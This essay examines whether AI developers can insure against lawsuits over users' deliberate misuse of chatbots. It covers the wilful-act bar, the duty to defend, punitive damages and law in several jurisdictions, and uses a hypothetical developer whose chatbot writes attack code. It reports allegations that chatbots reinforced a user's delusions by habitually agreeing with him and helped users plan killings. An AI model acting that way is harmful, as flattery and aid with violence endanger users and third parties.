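# Can AI Developers Insure Against Liability for Deliberate Misuse, and Who Pays to Defend the Claims?

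## How liability insurance works and what AI developers are sued for

Liability insurance protects a person or company against the cost of lawsuits. The insurer agrees to pay what the insured owes to people it has harmed, up to a stated limit, and usually to pay the insured's lawyers too. Almost every large business buys it, including companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models, but AI developers face an unusual kind of claim. In several cases now before American courts, the plaintiffs allege that a killer planned the crime with a chatbot's help, and they are seeking damages from the chatbot's developer.

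It is uncertain whether insurance can cover such claims. Many legal systems have a wilful-act bar, a rule against insuring one's own intentional wrongdoing, and in nearly all of these cases someone acted intentionally. An insurer that owes nothing for the harm may also refuse to pay for the defence, so a developer could win its case and still have to pay a very large legal bill. In the United States, state law governs most of this, so the answer can vary by state.

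### What a policy promises

Marlow, a hypothetical developer, sells access to a chatbot and pays an insurer an annual premium. In return, the insurer promises to pay certain claims up to a limit of $10 million. Marlow must pay the first $1 million of any claim itself, an amount called the retention. The policy also contains exclusions, which remove particular kinds of loss from coverage. In court, the insured generally has to show that a claim falls within the insurer's promise to pay, and the insurer has to show that an exclusion applies.

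A liability insurer has two duties. The duty to indemnify is the obligation to pay a judgment or settlement that the policy covers. The duty to defend is the obligation to pay for the insured's defence in a lawsuit that might be covered, whether or not the claim has merit. Nobody knows whether the insurer must indemnify until the case ends and the facts are settled, but the insured needs lawyers in the first week. Courts therefore decide the duty to defend mainly by comparing the plaintiff's complaint with the policy and asking whether any allegation could lead to a covered loss. This makes the duty to defend broader than the duty to indemnify, and also heavily dependent on how the plaintiff's lawyers word the complaint.

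Defence costs (lawyers' fees, expert fees and the other expenses of answering a claim) may or may not count towards the limit. Suppose Marlow spends $4 million on its defence and then settles for $8 million. If defence costs sit outside the limit, Marlow pays its $1 million retention and the insurer pays the other $11 million. If they sit inside it, the $3 million the insurer spends on the defence reduces the limit to $7 million, so Marlow pays the last $1 million of the settlement as well as its retention. In a long case with dozens of plaintiffs, defence costs that count towards the limit can use it up before trial.

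Companies spread their risks over several policies, and four of them matter here.

General liability insurance pays for bodily injury and property damage, and usually for a short list of other wrongs such as defamation. Coverage requires an "occurrence", which most policies define as an accident. Most policies also have an expected-or-intended exclusion, which removes coverage for injury that the insured expected or meant to cause. Under the standard American form, the insurer pays defence costs in addition to the policy limit.

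Technology errors-and-omissions insurance covers customers' losses when a product or service fails to work as it should, such as when a faulty software update stops a client's warehouse for a week. Cyber insurance covers intrusions into computer systems, including the cost of restoring data and the lawsuits that follow a leak. Directors-and-officers insurance covers claims against a company's managers over how they ran it, and many such policies also protect the company itself against suits by shareholders. In all three, defence costs normally come out of the policy limit. Errors-and-omissions and directors-and-officers policies commonly exclude bodily injury, and many cyber policies do too.

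When a family sues over a death, the general liability policy is the natural place to look for cover, even if the defendant is a software company and the family has also sued its chief executive. It is also the policy whose wording deals most directly with accident and intent.

### Three things that "intentional" can mean

Suppose Reed, who has a grudge against a hospital, persuades a chatbot developed by Marlow to write code that switches off the hospital's patient monitors. A patient dies, and the family sues Marlow. Reed acted deliberately, but how Marlow's liability insurance applies depends on what Marlow knew and wanted.

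In the simplest version of the story, Marlow was at worst careless. It tested the chatbot before release but missed this weakness, or its monitoring software failed to flag Reed's questions. The family claims negligence, arguing that a reasonable developer would have caught the problem. This is third-party misuse, in which a user, here Reed, does harm deliberately and the developer is accused only of carelessness.

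In a variation of this example, Marlow's own testers reported in writing three weeks before launch that the chatbot produced working code for attacking this make of monitor in one out of five attempts, and they asked for a delay. The executives read the report and launched anyway because a competitor was about to launch. This is a knowing release, a decision to deploy a model while aware of a specific serious danger. None of the executives wanted a patient to die, so the hardest question in this subject is whether a knowing release amounts to intent. Courts disagree on the answer.

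In the last version, Marlow's founder hates the hospital, has his engineers tune the chatbot to attack its monitors, and gives it to Reed for that purpose. The wilful-act bar exists for cases like this, where the harm is intended, and hardly anyone argues that insurance should pay for them. No plaintiff in the cases below appears to allege anything similar, although the word "intentional" tends to make the other two situations sound like this one.

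When the dead patient's family files its complaint, its lawyers have not seen the testers' report and can only guess that one exists. They will usually allege both that Marlow was careless and that it knew of the danger, then wait for its internal documents to show which is right. They have reason to stress knowledge, because it opens the way to punitive damages (damages that punish and deter, on top of compensation), but also to keep the negligence claim alive, because insurers are far more likely to pay for negligence. The second reason is weaker against the largest AI developers, which are rich enough to pay damages themselves, so plaintiffs lose little by using the harsher wording. That wording may leave the developer without an insurer to defend it. A court has already ruled that Meta's insurers need not defend it against suits over social media, because of how the plaintiffs had described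 the company's conduct.

### Suits over violence by chatbot users

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after months of conversation with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. His estate sued in federal court in San Francisco, alleging wrongful death and negligence. Its lawyers argue in Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Massachusetts* that ChatGPT deepened his delusions by habitually agreeing with him. Adams's estate sued separately in a California state court, which has since joined the case to a dozen others alleging product liability and consumer fraud.

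OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to throw out the son's case because the mother's was already under way, but he refused on 13 April 2026. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports his reasoning: whether the chatbot encouraged violence towards others, and so caused Adams's death, is a different question from whether it encouraged self-harm and caused Soelberg's. Both cases continue. Seeborg ruled only on the overlap between the two courts, not on fault. His distinction matters for insurance because only the mother's death is third-party misuse: a user deliberately killed somebody else, and her estate blames the design of the product he used.

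The shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025 is closer to the story of Marlow and Reed. Phoenix Ikner, accused of killing two men there, has pleaded not guilty. The family of one victim, Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI in May 2026. They say the chatbot explained how to operate weapons and advised on when the campus would be busiest (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*). The family is suing for wrongful death, gross negligence, product liability and failure to warn. Gross negligence means carelessness so extreme that it shows disregard for other people's safety, and it falls somewhere between plain third-party misuse and a knowing release. The family wants both compensatory and punitive damages (Cyprus Mail, 2026, *Family of Florida mass shooting victim sues OpenAI in US court*).

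OpenAI argued in response to the Florida State suits that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. By October, three such suits were pending, and OpenAI had told the court that a chatbot's maker is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field (2026), *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs then amended their complaints, and by 25 November OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the amended versions too (Mathur-Ashton (2026), *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

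Whether ChatGPT is a product affects what a plaintiff must prove. Someone who sues over a defective product can often win without proving that the maker was careless, so long as the defect made the product unreasonably dangerous, whereas someone who sues over a bad service generally has to prove negligence. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let a product claim go forward against Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who took his own life had brought the suit. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) explains that Conway held that the service could count as a product and that the defendants owed a duty of care sufficient to support a negligence claim. Rinkerman cautions that a ruling at this stage tests only whether the complaint is adequate, and the allegations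 may turn out to be false. The case also concerned self-harm rather than violence by a third party, so it helps the Florida State families more on the product question than on whether OpenAI is liable for someone else's crime.

The largest group of suits arose from a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police. She opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting. The families of seven victims sued in April, and people who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints on 2 September. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the attack.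 The September plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat and recommended notifying the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that officials responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the claims about who took part in that decision false.

British Columbia has filed its own suit against OpenAI in California, alleging unsafe design and negligence. The province wants OpenAI to pay for a new school, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

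These allegations do not quite fit either third-party misuse or a knowing release. A knowing release involves a known danger in the model, whereas here the company allegedly knew about a threat from one customer and kept silent about her. If a jury came to believe that employees identified the threat and managers chose to do nothing, an insurer would surely argue that this was no accident, and coverage would be doubtful. OpenAI has said that the conversations did not meet its threshold for reporting users to the police, which Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) gives as an "imminent and credible" risk. On that account, the company at worst misjudged a borderline case, which is ordinary negligence and the sort of mistake liability insurance was designed to cover.

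OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, arguing in the first seven that British Columbia would be the better place to hear them. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, counted dozens of such motions by mid-September. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (CityNews, 2026) reported that on 3 December the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered most of the shooter's ChatGPT logs made public. She allowed only narrow redactions, chiefly of guidance on making explosives and other weapons. According to Infobae, the complaints were to be filed with most of their redactions removed on 8 December.

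Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a new suit, filed in November 2026, that accuses ChatGPT's maker of giving a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" to murder her husband.

Developers may not be able to rely on the federal immunity that protects online platforms. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information provided by others, which is why a social network is seldom liable for its users' posts. A chatbot generates its own replies, so a court may well decide that the developer helped to create the harmful content and is not immune. Plaintiffs can also avoid the immunity by suing over the product's design.

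### Suits by the states

Kentucky sued Character Technologies early in 2026, in what Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the first state action against an AI chatbot. The state relies on consumer-protection and privacy law. It alleges that the company told parents the service was safe for minors while its age checks and filters were easy to get around, and that children suffered physical and mental harm. It wants a permanent injunction, civil penalties and disgorgement, which would require the company to hand over its profits. The case was pending in May 2026. Kentucky does not allege that a user attacked anyone, so this is not a misuse case. It still shows why the word "intentional" is a problem, because the state alleges that the chatbots were "intentionally modeled to simulate friendship, empathy, and trust", and a company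 can design something on purpose without wanting to hurt the people who use it.

Florida's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, comes much nearer to alleging a knowing release. In June 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleged that the company had "knowingly released" ChatGPT while suppressing internal safety warnings, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. To support this, the state alleges that OpenAI cut the safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model to a single week to launch ahead of Google. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that the ten counts include negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation, deceptive trade practices and public nuisance. The complaint therefore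 combines accusations that sound like an accident with others that sound like fraud.

Florida is seeking damages, an injunction and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Penalties charged per violation can grow very large. Tom's Hardware points to New Mexico's case against Meta, in which a jury found 75,000 violations and the penalty, at the maximum of $5,000 each, came to $375 million. The same number of violations at Florida's maximum would bring a penalty of $750 million.

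OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, and a judge there sent it back in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Uthmeier then asked the state court for a temporary injunction, including bans on developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval and on offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida (WLRN, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only with additional safeguards. In late October, The Wall Street Journal's *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* described the request but did not report a decision on it.

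Much of what the two states ask for would be difficult to insure even if nobody had intended harm. A general liability policy pays damages because of injury or property damage. Insurers commonly argue that civil penalties and profits a company has to give back are not damages in that sense. The policy also would not reimburse OpenAI for a training run that a Florida judge had stopped. The victims' families, however, mostly want compensation for a death or an injury, which a liability insurer would ordinarily pay.

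## The case that deliberate harm cannot be insured

On one view, no insurer should pay for harm that somebody meant to cause, even when the victims badly need the money. The rule is far older than AI, and the simplest argument for it is that insurers have to estimate how often a loss will happen, because they collect premiums from many customers to pay the few who suffer one. They therefore need the loss to be a matter of chance, which lawyers call fortuity. A warehouse fire is fortuitous if lightning starts it, but not if the owner does, because the owner then decides whether and when the building burns.

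California has written the requirement into statute. Section 250 of the *California Insurance Code* allows people to insure against "any contingent or unknown event", meaning one that may never happen, or that has happened without their knowing. Academic tests of insurability include the same idea. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using six criteria for an insurable risk, including randomness and the absence of an intentional act or moral hazard. The paper treats the exclusion of intentional acts as a familiar problem that AI has changed only superficially.

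Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Marlow, the hypothetical chatbot developer, had a report from its testers that the chatbot could write code for attacking patient monitors. Suppose delaying the launch would cost $4 million in lost sales, and launching on time carries a one-in-two chance of an $11 million judgment. Without insurance, launching on time costs Marlow $5.5 million on average, so waiting is cheaper. With a $10 million policy and a $1 million retention, launching on time costs Marlow only $500,000 on average, so waiting is more expensive. The insurer could restore the incentive to wait by adding its expected loss of $5 million to the premium, but only if it knew about the testers' report, which Marlow has little reason to mention once it has signed the policy.

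The problem is worst when the insured wants the harm to happen. In the version where Marlow's founder hates the hospital, he can make the loss certain whenever he likes, so the premium would have to be at least as large as the damages. If the insurer paid anyway, it would have to recover the money from its other customers, and companies that had hurt nobody would help pay for his attack.

### What the California statutes forbid

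California law matters a great deal here because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco and many of the suits against it are in California courts. Under section 533 of the state's Insurance Code, which dates from the 1870s, insurers do not have to pay for a loss caused by the insured's "wilful act", but they remain liable when the cause is negligence by the insured, its agents or anyone else (FindLaw, *California Code, Insurance Code*). Courts read the section into every policy, so a California court would not enforce an insurer's explicit promise to cover its customer's wilful acts.

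Most negligence involves a wilful act. A driver who speeds, for example, usually means to press the accelerator. If section 533 applied to every intentional act, car insurance would be nearly worthless, so the courts require something worse than deliberately doing a careless thing, though they have not settled exactly what. In December 2023 a state appeal court considered for the first time whether the section bars coverage for employer retaliation claims, which sound deliberate by definition. Police officers had accused the city of Whittier of disciplining them for objecting to its conduct. The court held that section 533 did not bar coverage for the suit, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Insurance Code Section 533 Does Not Necessarily Bar Coverage*.

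Lawyers often cite section 533 together with section 1668 of the Civil Code. Under section 1668, contracts that exempt anyone from responsibility for their own fraud, for "willful injury to the person or property of another", or for breaking the law are against public policy (FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*). The section seems to forbid liability insurance for deliberate harm as well, and insurers have argued that it does.

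The courts have generally rejected that argument. In the California Court of Appeal's *State Farm Fire & Casualty Co. v. Eddy* (1990), a woman sued Mark Eddy for infecting her with herpes, and his home insurer sought a ruling that it did not have to defend him or pay the claim. Eddy said he had tested negative the year before and believed he was not infected. The court held that section 1668 did not apply to his policy. Unlike a contract that exempts a wrongdoer, which leaves the victim with nobody to sue, insurance gives the victim somebody who can pay. The court also rejected the insurer's claim that the injury was intentional. Eddy had meant to have sex, but the woman was suing over the disease, which by his account he had not meant to pass on. The California Court of Appeal's *Farnham v. Superior Court (Sequoia Holdings, Inc.)* (1997) later listed insurance contracts among the arrangements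 courts generally enforce despite section 1668, while noting that courts always strike down advance releases for fraud and other intentional wrongs.

Section 1668 still matters to a developer because it limits the obvious alternative to insurance, which is to exclude the liability by contract. In April 2025 the California Supreme Court held that a clause limiting damages for wilful injury is as unenforceable as one that removes them altogether (Daily Journal's *California Supreme Court finds parties cannot contract away liability for willful injury* (2025)). In that case, one food company had accused another of intentionally undercutting its business. A cap in Marlow's terms of service would therefore fail against a customer whom Marlow had wilfully injured. It probably wouldn't help against the dead patient's family either, since they never agreed to the terms.

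### Acts that are harmful in themselves

The leading case on section 533 is *J. C. Penney Casualty Ins. Co. v. M. K.*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1991. A man had sexually abused a friend's five-year-old daughter over about nine months. He went to prison, and the child and her mother won $500,000 from him in a civil suit. They wanted his home insurer to pay it. Before trial they had dropped every claim of intentional wrongdoing and kept only negligence, and the man had agreed that he was negligent towards the child. He later testified that he knew his conduct was wrong but had not intended to hurt her, and a psychologist supported him.

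The court ruled for the insurer. Justice David Eagleson wrote that section 533 allows coverage for negligent and even reckless acts, but that some acts are so inherently harmful that intending the act is the same as intending the harm. In those cases an insurer need not prove that the insured wanted to injure anyone, and evidence of a kinder motive is irrelevant. Someone who shoots another person in the head at close range intends to injure them, whether the motive is robbery or self-defence. The motive only affects whether the shooting was wrongful.

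The jury's finding that the man was negligent did not help the family either. The insurer had defended him while reserving its right to deny coverage, so the verdict did not prevent it from arguing later that he had acted intentionally. Careful pleading therefore may not secure insurance money. Even if the families suing OpenAI dropped every allegation that the company knew of the danger, its insurers could still argue that it knew, provided they had reserved their rights.

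A supporter of the strict view might argue that releasing a dangerous model can be inherently harmful, because code for switching off patient monitors has no innocent use and a company that knowingly supplies it has therefore intended the result. The argument works for Marlow's founder, who wants the attack to happen, but it is much less convincing for executives who launch a general-purpose chatbot with a known flaw. Child abuse always causes harm, whereas the chatbot causes harm only if someone like Reed looks for the flaw, and most customers never will. The California Supreme Court also said explicitly that it was deciding only about child abuse, although California courts have since applied section 533 to other wrongdoing, including some in which the insured knew that harm was almost certain.

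Justice Allen Broussard's dissent shows how unclear the category of uninsurable harm could become. Under an earlier decision, section 533 applied only where the insured acted with a "preconceived design to inflict injury", and he thought the majority had abandoned that test for a vague one based on blame. He pointed out that most people would blame a drunk driver who kills four pedestrians more than someone who deliberately hits another person on the arm without lasting injury, yet only the driver can be insured. He also objected that the majority had given too little weight to the victims, who needed the insurance money.

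### Punitive damages

The bar on insurance is strongest when damages are meant to punish. The California Supreme Court case *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Transamerica Ins. Co.* (1999) arose from a 1982 accident in Colorado, in which another vehicle hit George Miller's truck. The windscreen popped out, and he was thrown through the opening and left quadriplegic. Solaglas, the company that had installed the windscreen, routinely sealed windscreens with silicone, although the truck manufacturer's manual and industry safety standards required urethane. The job took half an hour, but Solaglas told its shops to charge for 2.8 hours.

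Miller offered to settle for a sum within the limits of Solaglas's insurance. The insurer, Transamerica, refused, and a jury then awarded him $5.1 million in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages. Transamerica and a second insurer paid the compensation. PPG, which had bought Solaglas, had to pay the $1 million and sued Transamerica to recover it, arguing that a reasonable settlement would have avoided the punitive damages.

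PPG lost by four votes to three. Justice Joyce Kennard accepted that the refusal to settle might have helped to cause the punitive award, but she would not let PPG recover it from the insurer. She reasoned that an insurer's carelessness should not reduce what a deliberate wrongdoer owes, and that punitive damages would not punish or deter if an insurer paid them and passed the cost to the public through higher premiums. Her third reason was that California already forbids insurers to indemnify punitive damages, so PPG could not get around that ban by suing its insurer.

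Justice Stanley Mosk, dissenting, doubted the deterrence argument. He argued that no company would misbehave in the hope that its insurer would later wrongfully refuse a settlement and have to pay the damages. He also argued that being sued is itself a kind of punishment, because the company spends years and a lot of money on the case even if it eventually recovers the damages. His argument is persuasive on the facts of PPG, where the insurer was also accused of wrongdoing, but less so for an ordinary policy that promises from the start to pay punitive damages, since a company could count on that promise when deciding how to behave.

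Insurers paid the victim the whole $5.1 million in compensation, but the company had to pay the punitive award itself. The Colorado appeal court had upheld that award because jurors could find that Solaglas knew of the risk and disregarded it. That is close to an AI developer releasing a model despite a known risk. Whether section 533 barred the insurers' payment was not an issue in the case, so it is an example of such a payment but not a precedent for allowing it.

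The rule is harder to apply to a settlement, because no judge or jury has yet found that the company deserves punishment. The California Supreme Court acknowledged that a company that settles escapes punitive damages, and it quoted New York's highest court, which had called this an unavoidable side effect of letting victims be paid quickly. A California appeal court had held in 1997 that an insurer need not add money to a settlement just to dispose of a claim for punitive damages. In practice, compensatory and punitive damages are hard to separate in a single negotiated sum, so a developer and its insurer can easily disagree about how much of it is punitive.

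A separate California statute, section 533.5 (reproduced by Justia), bars insurance policies from covering fines, penalties or restitution in certain unfair-competition and false-advertising suits brought by public prosecutors.

### How the answer changes between jurisdictions

New York reaches similar results through court decisions instead of a statute. In *Public Service Mutual v. Goldfarb*, a 1981 case about a dentist accused of sexually abusing a patient, the state's highest court said that a person who intentionally injures someone cannot be indemnified, but a person whose intentional act causes an unintended injury can be. It also refused to allow insurance for punitive damages. Under that approach, whether insurance could cover a knowing release would depend largely on whether the company intended the injury, not just the release. Colorado also forbids insurance for punitive damages,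 while Arkansas does not, as the California Supreme Court noted.

Delaware is the most permissive of the states that matter to AI companies. It has allowed insurance for punitive damages since *Whalen v. On-Deck* (1986), and its Supreme Court allowed insurance for fraud in *RSUI Indemnity Co. v. Murdock* (2021). David Murdock, the chief executive of Dole Food, took the company private in 2013, and a Delaware judge found that he had deceived its directors and shareholders to get a lower price. Murdock settled, as did the defendants in a related shareholder suit. RSUI, one of Dole's directors-and-officers insurers, refused to pay its $10 million share.

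RSUI argued that California law applied because Dole had its headquarters there and the policy had been arranged there. Under California's section 533, RSUI might not have had to pay. The court chose Delaware law because Dole was a Delaware corporation and the policy protected its directors and officers, whose duties Delaware law defined. It then held that Delaware had no public policy against insuring fraud. A Delaware statute lets companies buy insurance for their directors even against liabilities that the companies could not lawfully reimburse, and the court saw no reason to override the parties' agreement. The policy's own fraud exclusion did not apply because it required a final court judgment of fraud, and the settlement had come first.

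OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in San Francisco, so the same argument could decide whether their insurance pays. The answer may differ even between two policies held by one company. Suppose Marlow is in the same position and its shareholders sue the directors for concealing the testers' report. Under Delaware law, the directors-and-officers policy could pay even if the concealment was fraudulent. The dead patient's family would instead seek payment under Marlow's general liability policy. In *Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's v. Chemtura* (2017), Delaware's Supreme Court chose the law governing a company's general liability programme mainly by where the company had been based and had arranged its insurance. For Marlow, that would point to California and section 533, so the decision in Murdock's favour would help much less with the family's claim than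 with the shareholders' suit.

Companies try to settle the matter in advance. Some policies apply the law of whichever connected place is most favourable to insuring punitive damages, and some American companies buy separate cover for them from insurers in Bermuda. Neither approach is certain to work. A California court can refuse to apply the law chosen in a contract if doing so would violate one of the state's fundamental public policies and California has a greater interest in the dispute. The developer therefore has a reason to file first in Delaware, and the insurer has a reason to file first in California.

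English law also refuses to let people recover from insurers for their own deliberate wrongs, sometimes even when they did not mean to injure anyone. In *Gray v Barr* (1971), a man went to confront his wife's lover with a loaded shotgun, which went off during a struggle and killed the lover. A jury acquitted him of murder and manslaughter, but the Court of Appeal still held that his liability insurer did not have to pay. English courts are more lenient about insurance for punitive damages. In *Lancashire County Council v Municipal Mutual* (1996), the Court of Appeal allowed a police authority to insure against exemplary damages, the English equivalent, which it owed because of its officers' conduct. Motor insurance is an exception to the rule against recovery for deliberate wrongs, because a victim can often collect from a driver's insurer after a deliberate collision, even though the driver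 could not.

Under section 103 of Germany's Insurance Contract Act, a liability insurer need not pay if the policyholder intentionally and unlawfully caused the third party's loss. In German law, a policyholder who foresees harm and accepts it acts intentionally, even without wanting it, but the intent must extend to the harm as well as the act. The German insurers' association has also published model terms that exclude anyone who puts a product on the market knowing that it is defective or harmful. If Marlow had a German policy with those terms, it could lose its cover because its executives had read the testers' report, whether or not they accepted that a patient might die.

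In France, article L113-1 of the Insurance Code excludes losses from the insured's "intentional or dolosive" fault. French courts define intentional fault narrowly, requiring that the insured wanted the damage itself. Since 2020 the highest civil court has treated dolosive fault as a separate ground for exclusion, which covers deliberate conduct that the insured knew would inevitably cause damage. A one-in-five chance that the chatbot writes working attack code falls well short of inevitable damage, so a French court might well find that Marlow was still insured.

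### What the deterrence argument can decide

In all of these places except perhaps Delaware, the wilful-act bar clearly applies to Marlow's founder, who arms Reed because he wants the hospital's patients to die. He controls whether the loss happens, and insuring him would make the insurer's other customers pay for his crime. These are stronger reasons for the bar than deterrence, since a man willing to risk life in prison for murder is unlikely to be put off by having to pay the civil damages himself. But under the bar, the patient's family may collect nothing if Marlow goes bankrupt. The English motor rule avoids some of this problem by compensating the victim while still refusing to protect the driver.

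The moral hazard argument is too broad to rule out insurance for third-party misuse. Refusing to insure Marlow does not deter Reed, who is not a party to its policy. It might make Marlow test its chatbot more carefully, but refusing to insure a surgeon or a haulage company might make them more careful too, and the law lets both insure against negligence. Insurers have other ways to discourage carelessness, such as retentions, limits, inspections and higher premiums after a claim. If moral hazard alone were enough to forbid insurance, hardly any liability insurance would be left, and section 533 expressly preserves insurance for negligence.

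A knowing release is a harder case, because the executives had the testers' report and the insurer did not. In the earlier example, a policy could tip them towards launching, but only because the judgment was small enough for the policy to pay nearly all of it. If the likely judgment were $100 million, Marlow would have to pay $90 million itself, and a one-in-two chance of that would cost it $45 million on average. Waiting would cost $4 million, so it would be much cheaper even with insurance. The majority in PPG cited no evidence on how often insurance changes a company's behaviour, so the size of the effect remains a guess.

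In 1982 the California Supreme Court held that a drunk driver who knowingly took a dangerous risk could not insure against punitive damages, but that section 533 did not prevent insurance for the compensation owed to the victim. Applied to Marlow, that rule would let the patient's family collect compensation from the insurer, but the company would have to pay any punitive damages itself. The executives would still have a reason to wait, though a weak one if they thought a jury was unlikely to award punitive damages. To bar insurance for the compensation as well, a court would have to treat what the executives knew as equivalent to wanting the patient dead.

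## The case that a developer can insure against other people's misuse

People who hold the opposing view accept the wilful-act bar but think it has little to do with most of these lawsuits. The bar concerns the insured's own intent, and Reed, who used Marlow's chatbot to kill a hospital patient, is not insured under Marlow's policy. The patient's family is suing Marlow for failing to stop him, which is a negligence claim, the kind companies buy liability insurance to cover. A hotel that ignores a broken lock can usually insure against a lawsuit after an intruder attacks a guest, even though the intruder acted deliberately.

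Two California Supreme Court decisions support this view. Both are about child abuse, like the J. C. Penney case, but in each, someone other than the abuser sought the insurance money.

### The abuser's mother

The earlier decision is the California Supreme Court's *Minkler v. Safeco Ins.* (2010). Scott Minkler sued his Little League coach, David Schwartz, alleging that Schwartz had molested him over several years, sometimes in the home of Schwartz's mother, Betty. He also sued Betty for negligent supervision, alleging that she knew about the abuse and did nothing. Betty's home insurance from Safeco had a limit of $300,000 per occurrence and also insured David because he lived with her. Safeco refused to defend either of them. Minkler then won a default judgment of about $5 million against Betty and agreed not to collect it from her in return for her rights against Safeco.

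The policy excluded injury "expected or intended by an insured". Safeco argued that David was an insured and had intended the injury, so the exclusion removed cover for everyone on the policy. California courts normally read "an insured" that way. But Betty's policy also said that the insurance "applies separately to each insured". The court found the two provisions ambiguous when read together and asked what an ordinary buyer would expect. It concluded that Betty would expect her cover to depend on her own conduct, although it acknowledged that more courts elsewhere had sided with insurers.

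Marlow is in a better position than Betty because Reed is not an insured, so an exclusion for what "an insured" intended does not apply to him. Marlow would need the separate-insurance clause only if one of its own employees had deliberately helped Reed, since employees usually count as insureds under a company's general liability policy. The court also said that the public policy rule against insuring one's own sexual misconduct "does not bar liability coverage for others whose mere negligence contributed". Applied to Reed's attack, that reasoning is most of the argument for insuring third-party misuse.

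The Minkler decision is less helpful to a developer that knew of the risk of misuse when it released its model. Minkler's complaint alleged that Betty had seen the abuse, and Safeco argued that she must therefore have expected the injury herself. The court held that her son's intent did not bar her coverage, provided her own conduct fell outside the exclusion. Marlow's insurer could use the testers' report to make Safeco's argument against Marlow.

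### The abuser's employer

Safeco had not disputed that the abuse was an "accident", which a general liability policy normally requires. The California Supreme Court dealt with that question in *Liberty Surplus Ins. Corp. v. Ledesma & Meyer Construction Co., Inc.* (2018). Ledesma & Meyer was managing a building project at a middle school and assigned an assistant superintendent, Darold Hecht, to it. A 13-year-old pupil later alleged that Hecht had sexually abused her, and she sued the company for negligently hiring, retaining and supervising him. Liberty, the company's insurer, agreed to defend the company while reserving its rights, then asked a federal court to rule that it owed nothing.

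The federal judge sided with Liberty. He thought that hiring someone is a deliberate act, not an accident, even if the employer never wanted anyone hurt, and that the hiring was too remote from the abuse anyway. The federal appeals court asked the California Supreme Court for its view of state law, and the justices rejected both reasons.

The justices defined an accident as "an unexpected, unforeseen, or undesigned happening or consequence", judged from the insured's standpoint. The company meant to hire Hecht, but from its standpoint the abuse could still be an unexpected consequence of hiring him. To decide whether the company's negligence was too remote from the harm, the justices used the ordinary test from injury law, which asks whether the negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing it. This leaves an insurer little room to argue that its customer's mistake was too distant from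 the crime, because if it was, the customer is not liable and there are no damages to pay.

Justice Goodwin Liu agreed with the result but thought the majority had misidentified the accident. He wrote that the abuse, not the hiring, was accidental from the company's perspective. His reasoning favors an AI developer. Marlow released its chatbot on purpose, but Reed's attack might still be an accident from Marlow's point of view.

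The steps carry over fairly easily to Marlow's case. Marlow corresponds to the construction company and Reed to Hecht, while releasing the chatbot and monitoring its users correspond to hiring and supervising. The family would have to prove that Marlow's negligence was a substantial factor in the patient's death. If they did, Marlow could argue that the attack was an unexpected consequence of its own negligence.

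The comparison is weak in several places, though. An employer chooses its employees, can watch them at work and can dismiss them, but Marlow never chose Reed. California courts had also recognised claims for negligent hiring long before Ledesma, whereas OpenAI is contesting in the Florida State suits, among other things, whether a developer owes any duty to a stranger whom a user attacks. That uncertainty is mostly a problem for the plaintiffs, however, because if developers owe no such duty, they will win these cases and the insurance dispute will be about their legal bills.

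The number of users matters more. The construction company's case involved one man, Hecht, and the company might reasonably have been surprised by what he did. Suppose Marlow has 50 million users and one in five million tries to kill somebody with the chatbot's help. Marlow should expect about ten attempts and can't claim to be surprised that somebody tried. But a haulage company with thousands of lorries also knows that some will crash this year, and it can insure against the crashes because it doesn't know which lorries will crash or when. If knowing that some losses will happen ruled out insurance, large businesses could hardly buy any.

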